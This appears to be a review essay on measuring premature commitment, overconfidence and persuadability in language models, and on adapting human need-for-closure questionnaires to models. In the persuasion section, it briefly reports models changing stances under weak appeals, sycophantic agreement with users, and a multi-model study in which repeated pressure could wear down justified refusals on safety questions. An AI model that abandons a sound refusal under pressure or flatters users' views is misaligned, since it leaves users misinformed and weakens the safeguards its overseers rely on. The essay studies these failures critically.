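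Reasoning models seem to state their confidence more accurately, at least on some tasks. In Michael and colleagues' LifeEval test, a model gets a person's sex and an age they have reached, guesses when they will die, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true chance. The reasoning models stated 53.5% on average when the true figure was 54.2%, while the others stated 66.5% when it was 52.8%. The expected calibration error was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the others. Both groups guessed about equally well, so the quality of their guesses can't explain the difference.

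But a model can use death rates to work out the answer to a LifeEval question, and reasoning may help less with detecting that a recalled fact is wrong. The two groups also consisted of different models. In *Beyond Confidence*, the reasoning version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model overstated its accuracy on standard tasks by 22 points and the ordinary version by 41, but the two 30-billion-parameter versions both overstated theirs by about 17 points.

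More reasoning doesn't always help, either. GPT-5's Brier score on *ConfidenceBench* was 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort. The improvement from low to standard may come partly from more right answers rather than better calibration.

A debate can reveal overconfidence without an answer key. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 debates among ten models. After each of three rounds, the debaters privately rated their chance of winning. Only one side can win, so if both put their chances above 50%, at least one is overconfident.

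### How a model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

Psychologists call it "freezing" when someone holds on to an early answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model holds on to an answer just because it can see that the answer was its own.

The model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The next prompt showed either the model's own answer or "xx" in its place. It also included advice, supposedly from another model, that agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank. The prompt stated how accurate the adviser was, from 50% to 100%, and the model then gave a final answer. The same experiment wouldn't work on people, because they would remember their first answer.

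In this experiment, confidence means the calibrated token probability of the first answer, not a number the model states. The table gives results for Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. The last two rows compare its final confidence with what Bayes' rule would give.

| | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer, all conditions | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Changed its answer after opposing advice | 85.0% | 39.2% |
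| Confidence without advice | About right | 21 points too high |
| Confidence after opposing advice | 30 points too low | 9 points too high |

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on an answer by how much more likely the new evidence would be if the answer were right than if it were wrong. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, which is odds of 4 to 1, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The adviser would disagree 30% of the time if the model were right and 70% of the time if it were wrong. The odds become 4 × 0.3 to 1 × 0.7, or 12 to 7, which is 63%, so the model should keep its answer but be less sure of it.

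With the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, on average. In the example, a justified fall of 17 points becomes a fall of 43. The model is then only 37% sure of its first answer and switches. With the first answer shown, the advice had 2.0 times the justified effect, but seeing the answer raised confidence by 21 points. The model ends up 67% sure and keeps its answer. (These are averages and won't hold exactly for any one question.)

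One model can therefore be both stubborn and easily swayed, because its confidence rises too much when it sees its own answer and falls too much when it receives an objection. In the example, these two errors nearly cancel, and the final 67% is close to the correct 63%. When the model saw its answer and got no advice, only the first error applied, and it never changed its answer.

Gemma's clearest mistake was following an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss on a question with two options. The prompt stated that 50% was chance, but when Gemma's first answer was hidden and its initial confidence was below about 77%, it usually switched to the other option after the adviser disagreed. Advice that agreed with the first answer had about the right effect (1.1 times the justified change), so Gemma wasn't giving too much weight to all advice.

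Two further experiments help explain why the model kept answers it could see. In one, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one. It rejected the planted answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't just copying. In the other, the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model. The effect then disappeared: the model changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. It therefore seems to matter whether the visible answer is presented as the model's own.

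*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* supports this reading. In six open-weight models, confidence was up to 26% higher in the model's own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence.

These results don't show how strong the effect is in current models. Kumaran and colleagues also found it in GPT-4o and o1-preview, which are now old. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) found that a similar bias varied greatly with the prompt and might be weaker in larger models. The figures above come from the 2025 preprint by Kumaran and colleagues. The version later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* reaches the same two main conclusions.

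In an ordinary conversation, the model's earlier answers stay visible to it. A premature diagnosis may therefore be harder to correct there than in the blocking experiment by Feng and colleagues, where the diagnosis was hidden from the model.

### Belief changes and Bayes' rule

A model can also misjudge how strong the evidence is. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, had Llama-3.1-70B play two-player poker and collected 1,084 of its beliefs about the opponent's hand. They compared these beliefs with exact calculations that took the opponent's actions into account.

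The model's belief changes were three to six times too large and had almost no relation to those Bayes' rule required (correlation about 0.06). Ilanyan and Jain describe the changes as nearly fixed in size, however strong the evidence. The model also gave weak "trash" hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%.

This suggests another way for a model to look both stubborn and easily swayed. If its belief always moves by about 20 points, it will overreact to a weak clue that justifies a change of 5 points and underreact to a strong one that justifies 50. A test using only weak evidence would make it look gullible, and one using only strong evidence would make it look rigid. However, the poker study covers one older model, and some of the error may come from how the model expresses its beliefs as numbers.

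Extended reasoning appears to help models interpret evidence more than it helps them choose what evidence to gather. In the button task from *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, it reduced the loss in success rate from poor inference by 10.9 percentage points on average, but reduced the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0. Without extended reasoning, the button GPT-5 chose after 15 rounds had, on average, a 52% chance of being the biased one, given the evidence. With extended reasoning, this rose to 80%.

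Chen, Jörke and colleagues compared several ways for models to update their beliefs in *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*, and found that non-Bayesian shortcuts often led to better results on the task than exact Bayesian updates, so a departure from Bayes' rule is not always a mistake. The shortcuts probably did better because the models' own probabilities were wrong. Suppose a model greatly overestimates how often a disease causes a rash. If it applies Bayes' rule correctly to that estimate, seeing a rash will make it far too sure of the disease, and a cruder rule that changes its belief less may come closer to the truth. This problem matters less in the latitude and poker experiments, because the researchers set the adviser's accuracy and calculated the poker probabilities themselves.

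### Is changing one's mind open-mindedness?

Many disputes have no agreed answer, so researchers cannot easily calculate how far a belief should move. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) call a model open-minded on an issue if its stance differs under different sets of arguments. They took 107 contested US issues, with arguments for both sides, from an *Encyclopaedia Britannica* website. They used neutral questions to get the stances of nine models, but tested four of the models on only the ten most disputed issues. The models answered first without arguments and then with arguments for one side only, for both sides in a three-to-one ratio, or for both sides in equal numbers.

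A condition adds to the score only if the model's most common stance flips from its starting stance, and the amount added is the size of the change. A flip gets a weight of 1 when the arguments are one-sided, 2 when they are three to one, and 3 when they are balanced. The total is scaled to run from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4 scored highest on the full set, at 7.1, and Grok 3 scored highest on the most disputed issues, at 10.6.

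Under this definition, a program that counts arguments and sides with the majority, or keeps its stance if there is a tie, would score 33 on an issue where it starts fully in favour, about three times Grok 3's score. It would flip when all the arguments are against (1 point) and when three out of four are (2 points), which gives it 3 of a possible 9 points. It would get the same score if every argument were nonsense. A model that kept its stance because it read the arguments and found them weak would score zero, as would one that ignored them.

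The definition therefore measures whether arguments can change a model's position, but not whether the model changes it for good reasons. When given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, Llama 3.1 405B opposed the law every time. When the researchers added one argument in favour, the model opposed the law only 6.7% of the time. That could be good judgement if the added argument was excellent, but the score can't show this because the benchmark doesn't grade arguments.

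Claude Opus 4's score may also count flips where no argument persuaded the model. Without arguments, it declined to take a stance on gun control in 83.3% of responses, and it stopped declining once the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones. If the scoring treats declining as a starting stance, it counts this change as a flip.

Triedman and Shmatikov don't claim that a higher score is better. They write that the score fundamentally measures susceptibility to opinion manipulation, which describes it better than "open-mindedness" does.

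*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that models give way to poor reasons. One model tried to persuade another over ten rounds about moral dilemmas and safety questions, using either information or "elite cues", which are appeals to the views of prominent people. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases with information and 64.4% with elite cues. For DeepSeek V3.1, the figures were 37.8% and 42.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a clearer difference, at 27.2% and 15.1%.

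A famous supporter is usually a weaker reason to change a position than a relevant fact, so GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 were either too responsive to elite cues or not responsive enough to information. The comparison is imperfect because a persuading model can give wrong information. Some of the safety questions were requests that one model had refused and another had accepted. A model that drops a justified refusal after ten rounds of pressure would count as open-minded under the MillStone definition.

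A better definition would require a model to change its stance in response to good arguments but not bad ones. The signal detection formulas can measure this if H is the share of good arguments that change the model's stance and F is the share of bad ones that do. A model that changes its stance after 80% of good arguments and 75% of bad ones has a d′ of only 0.2. A model that changes its stance less often, after 60% of good arguments and 10% of bad ones, has a d′ of 1.5.

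Someone still has to decide which arguments are good. On a factual question, a tester can write two versions of an argument that are identical except for a known flaw in one of them. But on many of the MillStone issues, people disagree about the quality of the arguments as much as about the conclusion.

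## Human scales of closure and open-mindedness, and how to adapt them

Psychologists have studied open and closed minds for decades, mostly by asking people to describe themselves. This takes much less work than running an experiment with 1,050 medical case reports. One computerised questionnaire of 15 statements takes one minute, according to its manual, *Need For Closure Scale* (Borchert, 2026). If a model's responses showed how readily it settles on an answer, testers could screen every new model this way. But psychologists wrote these questionnaires for people, and they have argued for years about what the best-known one measures.

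### Seizing and freezing

The social psychologist Arie Kruglanski introduced need for closure, the desire for a definite answer, in 1990. *Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) describes two tendencies that follow from it. Urgency makes people seize on an answer that ends the uncertainty, and permanence makes them freeze on that answer to keep the uncertainty from returning. At a moment between seizing and freezing, the person comes to regard a hesitant guess as fact.

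Need for closure is a desire for any answer rather than a particular one. A patient with a high need for closure may prefer bad news about a lump to another week of waiting, while a patient who wants to hear that the lump is harmless wants a particular answer. A model that agrees with whatever the user believes also favors a particular answer, so it is not showing anything like a need for closure, even if it answers at once.

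The need for closure varies between people and within one person from hour to hour. Time pressure, noise, tiredness and dull tasks raise it, while serious consequences for mistakes can lower it. Kruglanski and Webster regard these situational effects as a major difference between their theory and older ones that sorted people into open-minded and closed-minded types. In *The Need for Closure*, an overview of his research, Kruglanski adds alcohol to the factors that raise the need. He also argues that people who never closed their minds could not make any decision, so a need for closure is not a fault in itself.

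*The need for closure concept disclosed* (Roets, 2007), a doctoral dissertation, summarises the experiments on need for closure in people. When this need is high, people think of fewer competing explanations and rely on the first information they get. Once they have decided, they search less and are harder to persuade. They may also be more confident in their judgements despite having explored less, which would combine premature commitment with overconfidence.

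Language models do things that resemble both seizing and freezing. Many of the models tested by Feng and colleagues diagnosed before the decisive finding arrived, and in the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B rarely gave up an answer it could see was its own. Kruglanski's theory attributes both tendencies to one underlying need. If something similar were true of models, those that stop searching earliest should also hold on to their answers most firmly. The two teams tested different models, so their results can't show whether this happens. The two behaviors could also have separate causes. For example, training that rewards prompt answers could make a model stop early, and a tendency to favor its own earlier text could make it keep its answer.

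### The original scale and the dispute over it

*Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* (Webster and Kruglanski, 1994) presents a 42-statement scale for measuring lasting differences between people. Respondents rate how far they agree with each statement. The statements cover five facets: preference for order, preference for predictability, decisiveness, discomfort with ambiguity, and closed-mindedness.

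Webster and Kruglanski checked whether the scale separated groups they expected to differ in need for closure, and compared it with measures of related traits. They also tested whether high scorers behaved like people whose situation had raised their need for closure. This last test is the most relevant for models because it compares what respondents say about themselves with what they do.

Outside the laboratory, the link between closure scores and behaviour is less simple. In *Need to know*, Raglan, Babush and Farrow (2014) gave a short closure scale to 312 obstetrician-gynaecologists and asked them about their practice. Doctors with high scores were less likely to raise several clinical questions at routine check-ups, as the theory would suggest, but they also tended to consult more sources before prescribing a new drug. Perhaps they disliked prescribing while unsure and looked things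 up to become sure. If so, a high need for closure can lead to more searching, and a tester could not assume that a high scorer will stop early. The doctors described their own practice, though, so the study doesn't show what they did with patients.

The dispute began in 1997, when Neuberg, Judice and West argued that the scale measures more than one thing. They found two factors (groups of items whose answers rise and fall together), one for decisiveness and one for the other four facets. In several later samples, people who scored higher on decisiveness tended to score lower on the rest. Someone who decides quickly but lives in disorder may therefore get the same total as someone who keeps a strict timetable but agonises over every choice.

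Neuberg and colleagues also objected that the scale overlapped too much with an existing measure, the Personal Need for Structure Scale. Kruglanski, De Grada and colleagues replied in *Psychological theory testing versus psychometric nay saying* (1997) that the overlap was to be expected, since both scales were meant to measure the same construct. They added that they had never claimed the scale was one-dimensional and did not need it to be, as long as the total score predicted the outcomes expected under the theory.

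A scale's total score can be useful without measuring a single trait. A school's average exam grade predicts how its pupils will do later, even though it mixes maths with French. But a tester who wants to know whether a model commits too early needs to know which facets produced a high total. It could come from a liking for order, which is irrelevant here, rather than from quick decisions or closed-mindedness.

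Studies in other countries mostly supported a two-factor structure. Mannetti, Pierro and colleagues (2002), in *A cross-cultural study of the need for cognitive closure scale*, found that two broad factors fitted best in samples from Croatia, Italy, the United States and the Netherlands. Kossowska, Van Hiel and colleagues (2002), in *The Need for Cognitive Closure Scale*, preferred the same structure in Polish, Flemish and Korean samples.

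In 2006, Roets, Van Hiel and Cornelis used tasks designed to measure seizing and freezing separately, and found that decisiveness and the other factor were both related to both tendencies about equally strongly. This contradicts Neuberg and colleagues' suggestion that decisiveness measures seizing and the other factor measures freezing.

### The ability to decide and the need to decide

A better explanation for the separate factor is that the decisiveness items were badly chosen. One of them was "When faced with a problem I usually see the one best solution very quickly." People may agree with this because they crave an answer or because they are good at solving problems. Mannetti and colleagues had already raised this objection, and Roets and Van Hiel tested it in four studies published in 2007, which Roets includes in the dissertation.

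They wrote new items about wanting a quick decision, such as preferring to decide quickly rather than sleep on it. The new items predicted seizing even after accounting for people's ability to decide, and the old ones did not. Scores on the new items also changed when the researchers manipulated people's motivation. Replacing the seven old items with six new ones produced a 41-item scale that fitted a single dimension better than before. This is good evidence that the old facet stood apart because of its wording, not because quick decisions are unrelated to need for closure.

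The distinction matters even more for a capable model. Suppose two models each solve 95 of 100 routine problems at the first attempt. Each then gets 100 more problems that all lack a necessary fact. One model asks for the fact 90 times, and the other guesses 90 times. Both could truthfully agree that they usually see the best solution quickly, because they do on the routine problems. Only the second set shows which one commits too early. An old-style decisiveness score would also tend to rise as models became more capable, even if they became no hastier.

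Psychologists can use separate scales to measure the need for cognitive structure and the ability to achieve it. In *Rethinking the need and ability to achieve cognitive structure*, Wethe analysed three measures of the need, including the closure scale, alongside measures of the ability. A tester can measure a model's ability directly by giving it problems that include all the necessary facts.

Need is harder to transfer. The new decisiveness items refer to cravings and impatience so that they don't also measure ability, which makes them a better measure for people but a less natural fit for a language model. A tester could instead define need by behaviour, as how readily a model answers after accounting for its ability to judge the evidence. In signal detection theory, this is close to the threshold c, while ability is closer to the sensitivity d′. This definition leaves out the motive at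 the centre of Kruglanski's theory, but it means the tester doesn't have to decide whether a model wants anything.

### The 15-item version

Many researchers found the full scale too long and used only a few of its items, often without reporting which. In *Item selection and validation of a brief, 15-item version*, Roets and Van Hiel (2011) created a short version meant as a standard. They combined 1,584 people's answers to the 41 items and kept the three items with the highest loadings from each facet. A loading is in effect the correlation between an item and whatever all the items have in common.

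The short version is about as consistent as the long one. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent the items are with one another that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.87 for the short version and 0.90 for the long one. When 93 people answered again a month later, their two scores correlated at 0.79 on the short version and 0.87 on the long one. The two versions correlated at 0.95, partly because the short version consists of items from the long one.

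The loadings also show what a high total mostly means. The table gives the median loading for each facet of the 41-item version.

| Facet | Example | Items | Median loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | "I enjoy having a clear and structured mode of life" | 10 | 0.61 |
| Predictability | "I dislike unpredictable situations" | 8 | 0.56 |
| Ambiguity | "I don't like situations that are uncertain" | 9 | 0.46 |
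| Decisiveness (new items) | "I would rather make a decision quickly than sleep over it" | 6 | 0.43 |
| Closed-mindedness | "I do not usually consult many different opinions before forming my own view" | 8 | 0.14 |

A high total score mainly indicates a preference for order and predictability. The closed-mindedness items are among the closest to premature commitment, but they are the least related to the total score. One of them, about considering as many opinions as possible when thinking about a problem, had a loading of about zero.

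Part of the reason may be wording, because five of the eight closed-mindedness items are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less need for closure. But the three reverse-keyed items on predictability all loaded above 0.4, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The mix of items may also matter. Since 18 of the 41 items are about order and predictability, what the items have in common will lean towards those facets. Either way, a model could get a high total by preferring tidy plans and clear instructions, even if it never answered a question too early.

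The short version has not always worked as a single scale either. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries* (2026), a study of attitudes to immigrants, found that the short version's original structure fitted the answers poorly and that four factors fitted best.

Pierro and Kruglanski published another revision in 2005 to measure seizing and freezing directly, with seven items for urgency (seizing) and seven for permanence (freezing). Silva-Alegria (2025), in *Psychometric Properties Of The Need For Cognitive Closure Scale*, gave it to 328 people in Peru. Neither a one-factor nor a two-factor model fitted all 14 items acceptably. An eight-item version fitted, but its reliability was modest (alphas of 0.67 and 0.60), and urgency and permanence correlated at only 0.15. An earlier Spanish study of all 14 items had found a correlation of 0.67 between the two.

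The Peruvian result doesn't show that seizing and freezing are nearly independent, because none of the four items kept for permanence is about sticking to an answer. They cover having things in their proper place, liking people with similar tastes, preferring clear activities, and discomfort at not finding a quick answer, and the last sounds more like seizing. The item about not wasting time on other solutions once you have one describes freezing well, but it counted towards urgency in the 14-item version and was dropped during item selection. Anyone who adapts this scale for models should go by the content of the items and ignore the labels.

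### Neighbouring measures

Several other measures cover some of the same ground.

| Measure | What it covers | Main difficulty for testing premature commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | Enjoyment of effortful thinking | A model can reason at length after its answer has become fixed |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Willingness to look for and weigh evidence against one's own view | A model can endorse this standard and not follow it |
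| Tolerance of ambiguity | Reactions to unclear or conflicting situations | Many items are about discomfort |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | Solving puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer | A model may know the puzzles already |

Many people enjoy hard thinking and still want it to end in a firm answer, so need for cognition is not simply the reverse of need for closure. Roets and Van Hiel found a correlation of only −0.29 between the two on the 41-item scale, compared with 0.80 between need for closure and need for structure.

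Among the human scales, those for actively open-minded thinking are closest in content to what a tester of models wants to know. Respondents rate their agreement with statements such as that people should consider evidence against their beliefs. But a model's training data includes many texts that recommend open-mindedness, and developers train it to give balanced answers, so it will probably agree with nearly all of these statements. If every model scores near the maximum, the scores can't distinguish models that weigh contrary evidence from those that don't.

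The Cognitive Reflection Test is a performance task, so it doesn't rely on self-description. In its best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. The intuitive answer is 10 cents, but that would make the total $1.20. The question contains all the information needed to solve it, so someone who says 10 cents has usually settled on an answer without checking it.

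The test measures skill at arithmetic along with the habit of checking, a flaw it shares with the old decisiveness items, which confused need with ability. The puzzle and its solution have also appeared in print many times, so a model may recall the answer. A better test would pair a new puzzle that has the same trap with a plain version of the same sum, to measure arithmetic alone.

### What the items take for granted

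Almost all of the 15 closure items assume something about the respondent that may not be true of a model. Several are about feelings, such as relief after a decision, irritation at someone who disagrees with the group, or impatience when a solution doesn't come. Others are about a daily life that a model doesn't have, with regular hours that suit the respondent's temperament and events whose causes the respondent might not understand. The longer version adds items about restaurants, friends, a messy room and the routine parts of a job or course.

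Items about disliking uncertain situations or ambiguous statements are less clear, because "dislike" could mean an unpleasant feeling or only a tendency to avoid something. A model could show that tendency by regularly choosing one reading of an ambiguous request instead of asking which the user meant. But researchers can't tell from the model's answer to the item which sense of "dislike" it used.

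Of the 15 items, only the one about not consulting many opinions is purely about conduct. It needs the least adaptation for models because it doesn't refer to feelings or to a life outside the conversation. But it also has the lowest loading in the short version, at 0.24, so it is the item most weakly related to the trait the scale measures in people. A tester who kept only the transferable items would have a different scale and would need new evidence about what it measures.

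### One item in five versions

A tester can use a scale item in five ways: keep its wording, rewrite it to describe observable behavior, turn it into a scenario with options, ask the model to choose between it and an equally attractive statement, or build a task from its content. The table shows all five versions of one invented closure item. Each version is paired with another that a consistent model should respond to in the opposite way, to catch models that agree with everything or always pick the same option.

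| Version | Closure item | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged wording | "I feel uneasy until a question has a definite answer." | "I feel at ease while a question stays open." |
| Observable conduct | "When a fault has two likely causes, I name one before asking anything." | "When a fault has two likely causes, I ask what would tell them apart before naming one." |
| Scenario with options | A user's laptop has stopped charging, and there is a spare charger in the house. Which reply would you send: "Buy a new charger" or "Try the spare one first"? | The same situation and replies, but the question is which reply you would avoid. |
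| Forced choice | Which describes you better: "I bring questions to a clear conclusion" or "I explain things in plain words"? | Which describes you better: "I keep questions open until the facts are in" or "I organise my answers well"? |
| Task | A user writes that their laptop has stopped charging. If the model asks, the user will try a spare charger and report the result. | The user's message adds that the laptop charges normally with a spare charger. |

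**Unchanged wording** allows a sound direct comparison with people only if the scale has measurement invariance, meaning it relates to its construct in the same way in both populations. Even small changes of format complicate the comparison. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a large survey of Americans, people rated the 15 closure items from 1 to 5, while Roets and Van Hiel used ratings from 1 to 6. An average of 3.5 is the midpoint of the 1-to-6 scale but above the midpoint of the 1-to-5 scale.

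The larger problem is that the item describes a feeling. A model that has learned to deny having feelings may strongly disagree with both the item and its partner. On a six-point scale, that scores 1 for the item and 6 for the partner, because the partner is reverse-keyed. The average of 3.5 looks like a moderate need for closure, but it reflects only two denials of feeling. The standard 15-item version would not reveal this because, as Borchert notes, it has no reverse-scored questions. On that version, the same model would get the lowest possible total, 15, by strongly disagreeing with every item, and a model that answered 5 to everything would get 75, which the manual classes as high.

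The version about **observable conduct** removes the feeling and makes a claim that a tester can check against real conversations. A person can answer it by recalling past behaviour, but a model usually has no record of its other conversations, so its answer is a prediction about itself or a repetition of what it has learned about how assistants behave. The better answer is also obvious, and a model trained to be helpful will probably choose it. The wording also leaves out how much of a burden the question would be, so even an honest "I name one first" would not always describe a fault.

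A scenario can specify how long it takes to check and what a hasty decision would cost. If trying a spare charger takes a minute and a new one costs money, a reply that recommends buying a new one first is premature. Psychologists call such items situational judgment tests, which can offer fixed options or ask for a written response (*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, 2026). The paper describes TRAIT, a set of 8,000 scenarios for models, which covers the Big Five personality traits and three darker ones, such as narcissism, but not need for closure.

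Fixed options make scoring easy but give the model a hint. A model that would never have thought of the spare charger can still recognise it as the sensible choice. A written response avoids this, but someone has to grade it. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) also criticises tests of this general type because often nobody has independently checked that the items measure the intended trait, and because many of the tasks are still closer to a questionnaire than to a realistic conversation.

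In a **forced-choice** format, the model picks between two statements, so it can't claim every virtue at once, and a tendency to agree has no effect. The statements have to be equally attractive, or the model will choose the better-sounding one. People's ratings of attractiveness may not be a good guide, since developers train models towards particular ideals. A tester could instead have models rate each statement separately, then pair statements with similar ratings.

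However, forced choices give only relative scores. If a model picks "I bring questions to a clear conclusion" over "I explain things in plain words", its replies may be very decisive or just not very plain. Two models with the same score can therefore differ a lot in how readily they commit. Pairing the statement about clear conclusions with many others would help, but it would make the questionnaire much longer.

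The task does not require the model to describe itself. In the first version, a model that tells the user to buy a charger has committed too early, because a simple test could have shown that the charging port was at fault. The second version keeps the wording but reverses the evidence, so that the old charger is clearly the problem. The model should then name the charger, and asking for more tests is needless delay. Testers can also give the same task to people and compare their answers with the model's, which they cannot do with the reworded items.

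A task still doesn't separate need from ability. A model might name the charger because it doesn't know that charging ports fail. To check, the tester can ask it in a separate conversation what might stop a laptop from charging. If it lists the port, ignorance was probably not the reason. One task also covers very little, so a general score would need many tasks on different subjects, each with a justified sufficiency point.

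Tasks borrowed from human research can also fail because the model already knows the answer. One candidate for a closure task is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to an arbitrary number they saw before estimating a quantity, which Roets lists among the effects that need for closure increases. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found almost no anchoring when models estimated the number of African countries. Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct figure, 54, in 99.95% of cases. A task whose answer the model already knows can't measure how it settles on an answer when it is unsure.

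The task is the best of the five for measuring premature commitment, because it records the behaviour itself and its partner penalises needless caution. Scenarios are an easier substitute when a tester can't simulate a user. The unchanged item is mainly useful for studying how models respond to human questionnaires.

### What researchers have tried

No one seems to have validated a closure scale for language models yet. However, *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) analyzes models' answers to psychological questionnaires, including the human Need for Closure Scale.

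The closure scale also appears in Zhang and Ma's study, but in a different role. They used models as "digital twins", where a model is given information about a particular person and answers as that person would. The people came from the 2,058 participants in the Twin-2K-500 survey. In the relevant part of the study, four models answered the 44 items of a Big Five personality questionnaire. The prompts ranged from basic facts such as age to a much fuller set of survey answers.

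Zhang and Ma then compared how the Big Five scores correlated with other psychological scales, including need for closure, in the real people and in their twins. People who are more open to experience, for example, tend to have a lower need for closure (a correlation of −0.47 with the short scale in Roets and Van Hiel's data). A good set of twins should reproduce such correlations. The most detailed prompts came closest, and prompts limited to the answers most relevant to personality did nearly as well. Basic facts about the person helped much less.

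Asking a model to answer a closure scale as a particular person tests imitation and does not measure how readily the model itself settles on an answer. Suppose one prompt describes Anna, who scores 80 on the scale, and another describes Ben, who scores 25. A perfect imitator would score 80 as Anna and 25 as Ben, even though the model is the same in both cases. The scores therefore describe Anna and Ben, and are evidence that the model can use what it was told about them. To describe the model, a tester would have to leave out the person and ask the model what it does in its ordinary role or, preferably, observe it in that role.

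The twins' answers also varied less than people's did. In the Twin-2K-500 data, no set of twins reached full measurement invariance with the humans, and more than half of the personality items differed significantly between the two in how strongly they were tied to their trait. Zhang and Ma warn against treating a model's questionnaire scores as interchangeable with human ones, including when the aim is to gauge the model's own "personality". They did not run the same check on the closure items. Until someone does, we can't assume that the same closure score means the same thing for a model and a person.

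## Response bias and the structure of models' questionnaire answers

Questionnaire designers usually check whether answers to different items are correlated. If people who accept one closure item tend to accept the others, the items have something in common, which designers usually assume is the construct they meant to measure. Cronbach's alpha summarizes these correlations in one number.

Answers to different items can also correlate because of how respondents use the answer scale. Suppose one model answers 2 to every item, another answers 4 and a third answers 5. Every item then separates the models in the same way, so alpha is 1, the highest possible value, whatever the items are about.

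A response bias is a tendency to favour one end of a scale, or one option label, whatever the item says. Alpha doesn't separate it from a trait if agreement always counts towards the trait, as it does on the 15-item scale. Reverse-keyed items do, because someone with a high need for closure will agree with "I feel uneasy until a question has a definite answer" and disagree with "I feel at ease while a question stays open", while someone who tends to agree will agree with both.

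### Separating trait from bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use a model in which an answer combines a trait, a response bias and noise:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait in scale points, and b is the bias, which is positive for a respondent who tends to pick high numbers. The key, k, is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Over many items the noise roughly averages out, which leaves

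mean answer to forward-keyed items: F = θ + b

mean answer to reverse-keyed items: R = 2m − θ + b

The trait moves the two means in opposite directions, and the bias moves them in the same direction. Subtracting R from F therefore removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = m + ½(F − R)

b = ½(F + R) − m

The table applies this to three invented models on a scale from 1 to 6, where the midpoint is 3.5. The last column gives each model's total on a 15-item scale with only forward-keyed items.

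| Model | F | R | Trait | Bias | Total on 15 forward-keyed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with most things | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 75 |
| Prefers closure | 5.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 75 |
| Denies every feeling | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 15 |

The first two models both total 75, which the manual for the 15-item closure scale classes as high. But the first has a trait of 3.6, barely above the midpoint, and would total 54 without its bias. A scale with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items would have shown this, because reverse scoring turns the model's 4.8 on the reverse-keyed items into 2.2, and the average of that and its 5.0 on the forward-keyed items is 3.6.

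When the bias is as extreme as the third model's, a trait of 3.5 is not evidence of a moderate need for closure.

### What separates 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five personality questionnaire and 24 scales and tasks about risk. They count each of the five personality traits as a separate instrument, for a total of 29. Ten of the models were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and 46 were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For comparison, the researchers used existing answers from 20,993 people who took the personality questionnaire and 1,507 who completed the risk instruments.

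They first checked whether respondents with a high F had a low R, as expected if respondents differ mainly in the trait. In people, the correlation between the two means ranged from −0.69 to −0.82, depending on the personality trait. In the models, it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81. Models that agreed more with statements such as "I worry about things" also tended to agree more with statements such as "I keep my cool".

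If ρ is this correlation, the share of the variation due to bias is (1 + ρ) / 2. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so the share was 9% in people and 84% in models. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models.

These percentages describe differences between respondents, not the make-up of each answer. If all 56 models were equally agreeable, agreeableness could not explain any of the differences between them, and bias would account for 100%. The result therefore doesn't prove that models have no traits, but it does undermine comparisons between models, which a tester needs to find out which model is hastiest.

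The models' answers also looked less consistent on instruments with a larger share of reverse-keyed items. Across the 29 instruments, that share correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −0.41 in people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero.

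The three-part model predicts this fall. After reverse scoring, a bias makes items with the same key correlate positively and items with opposite keys correlate negatively. These effects nearly cancel on a balanced scale, so any remaining consistency has to come from the trait. A good deal remained in people, but in models alpha went negative on some balanced instruments, reaching −0.52 on one task. Alpha can be negative when the trait contributes almost nothing, because a balanced scale has slightly more pairs with opposite keys than with the same key (25 against 20 on a ten-item scale).

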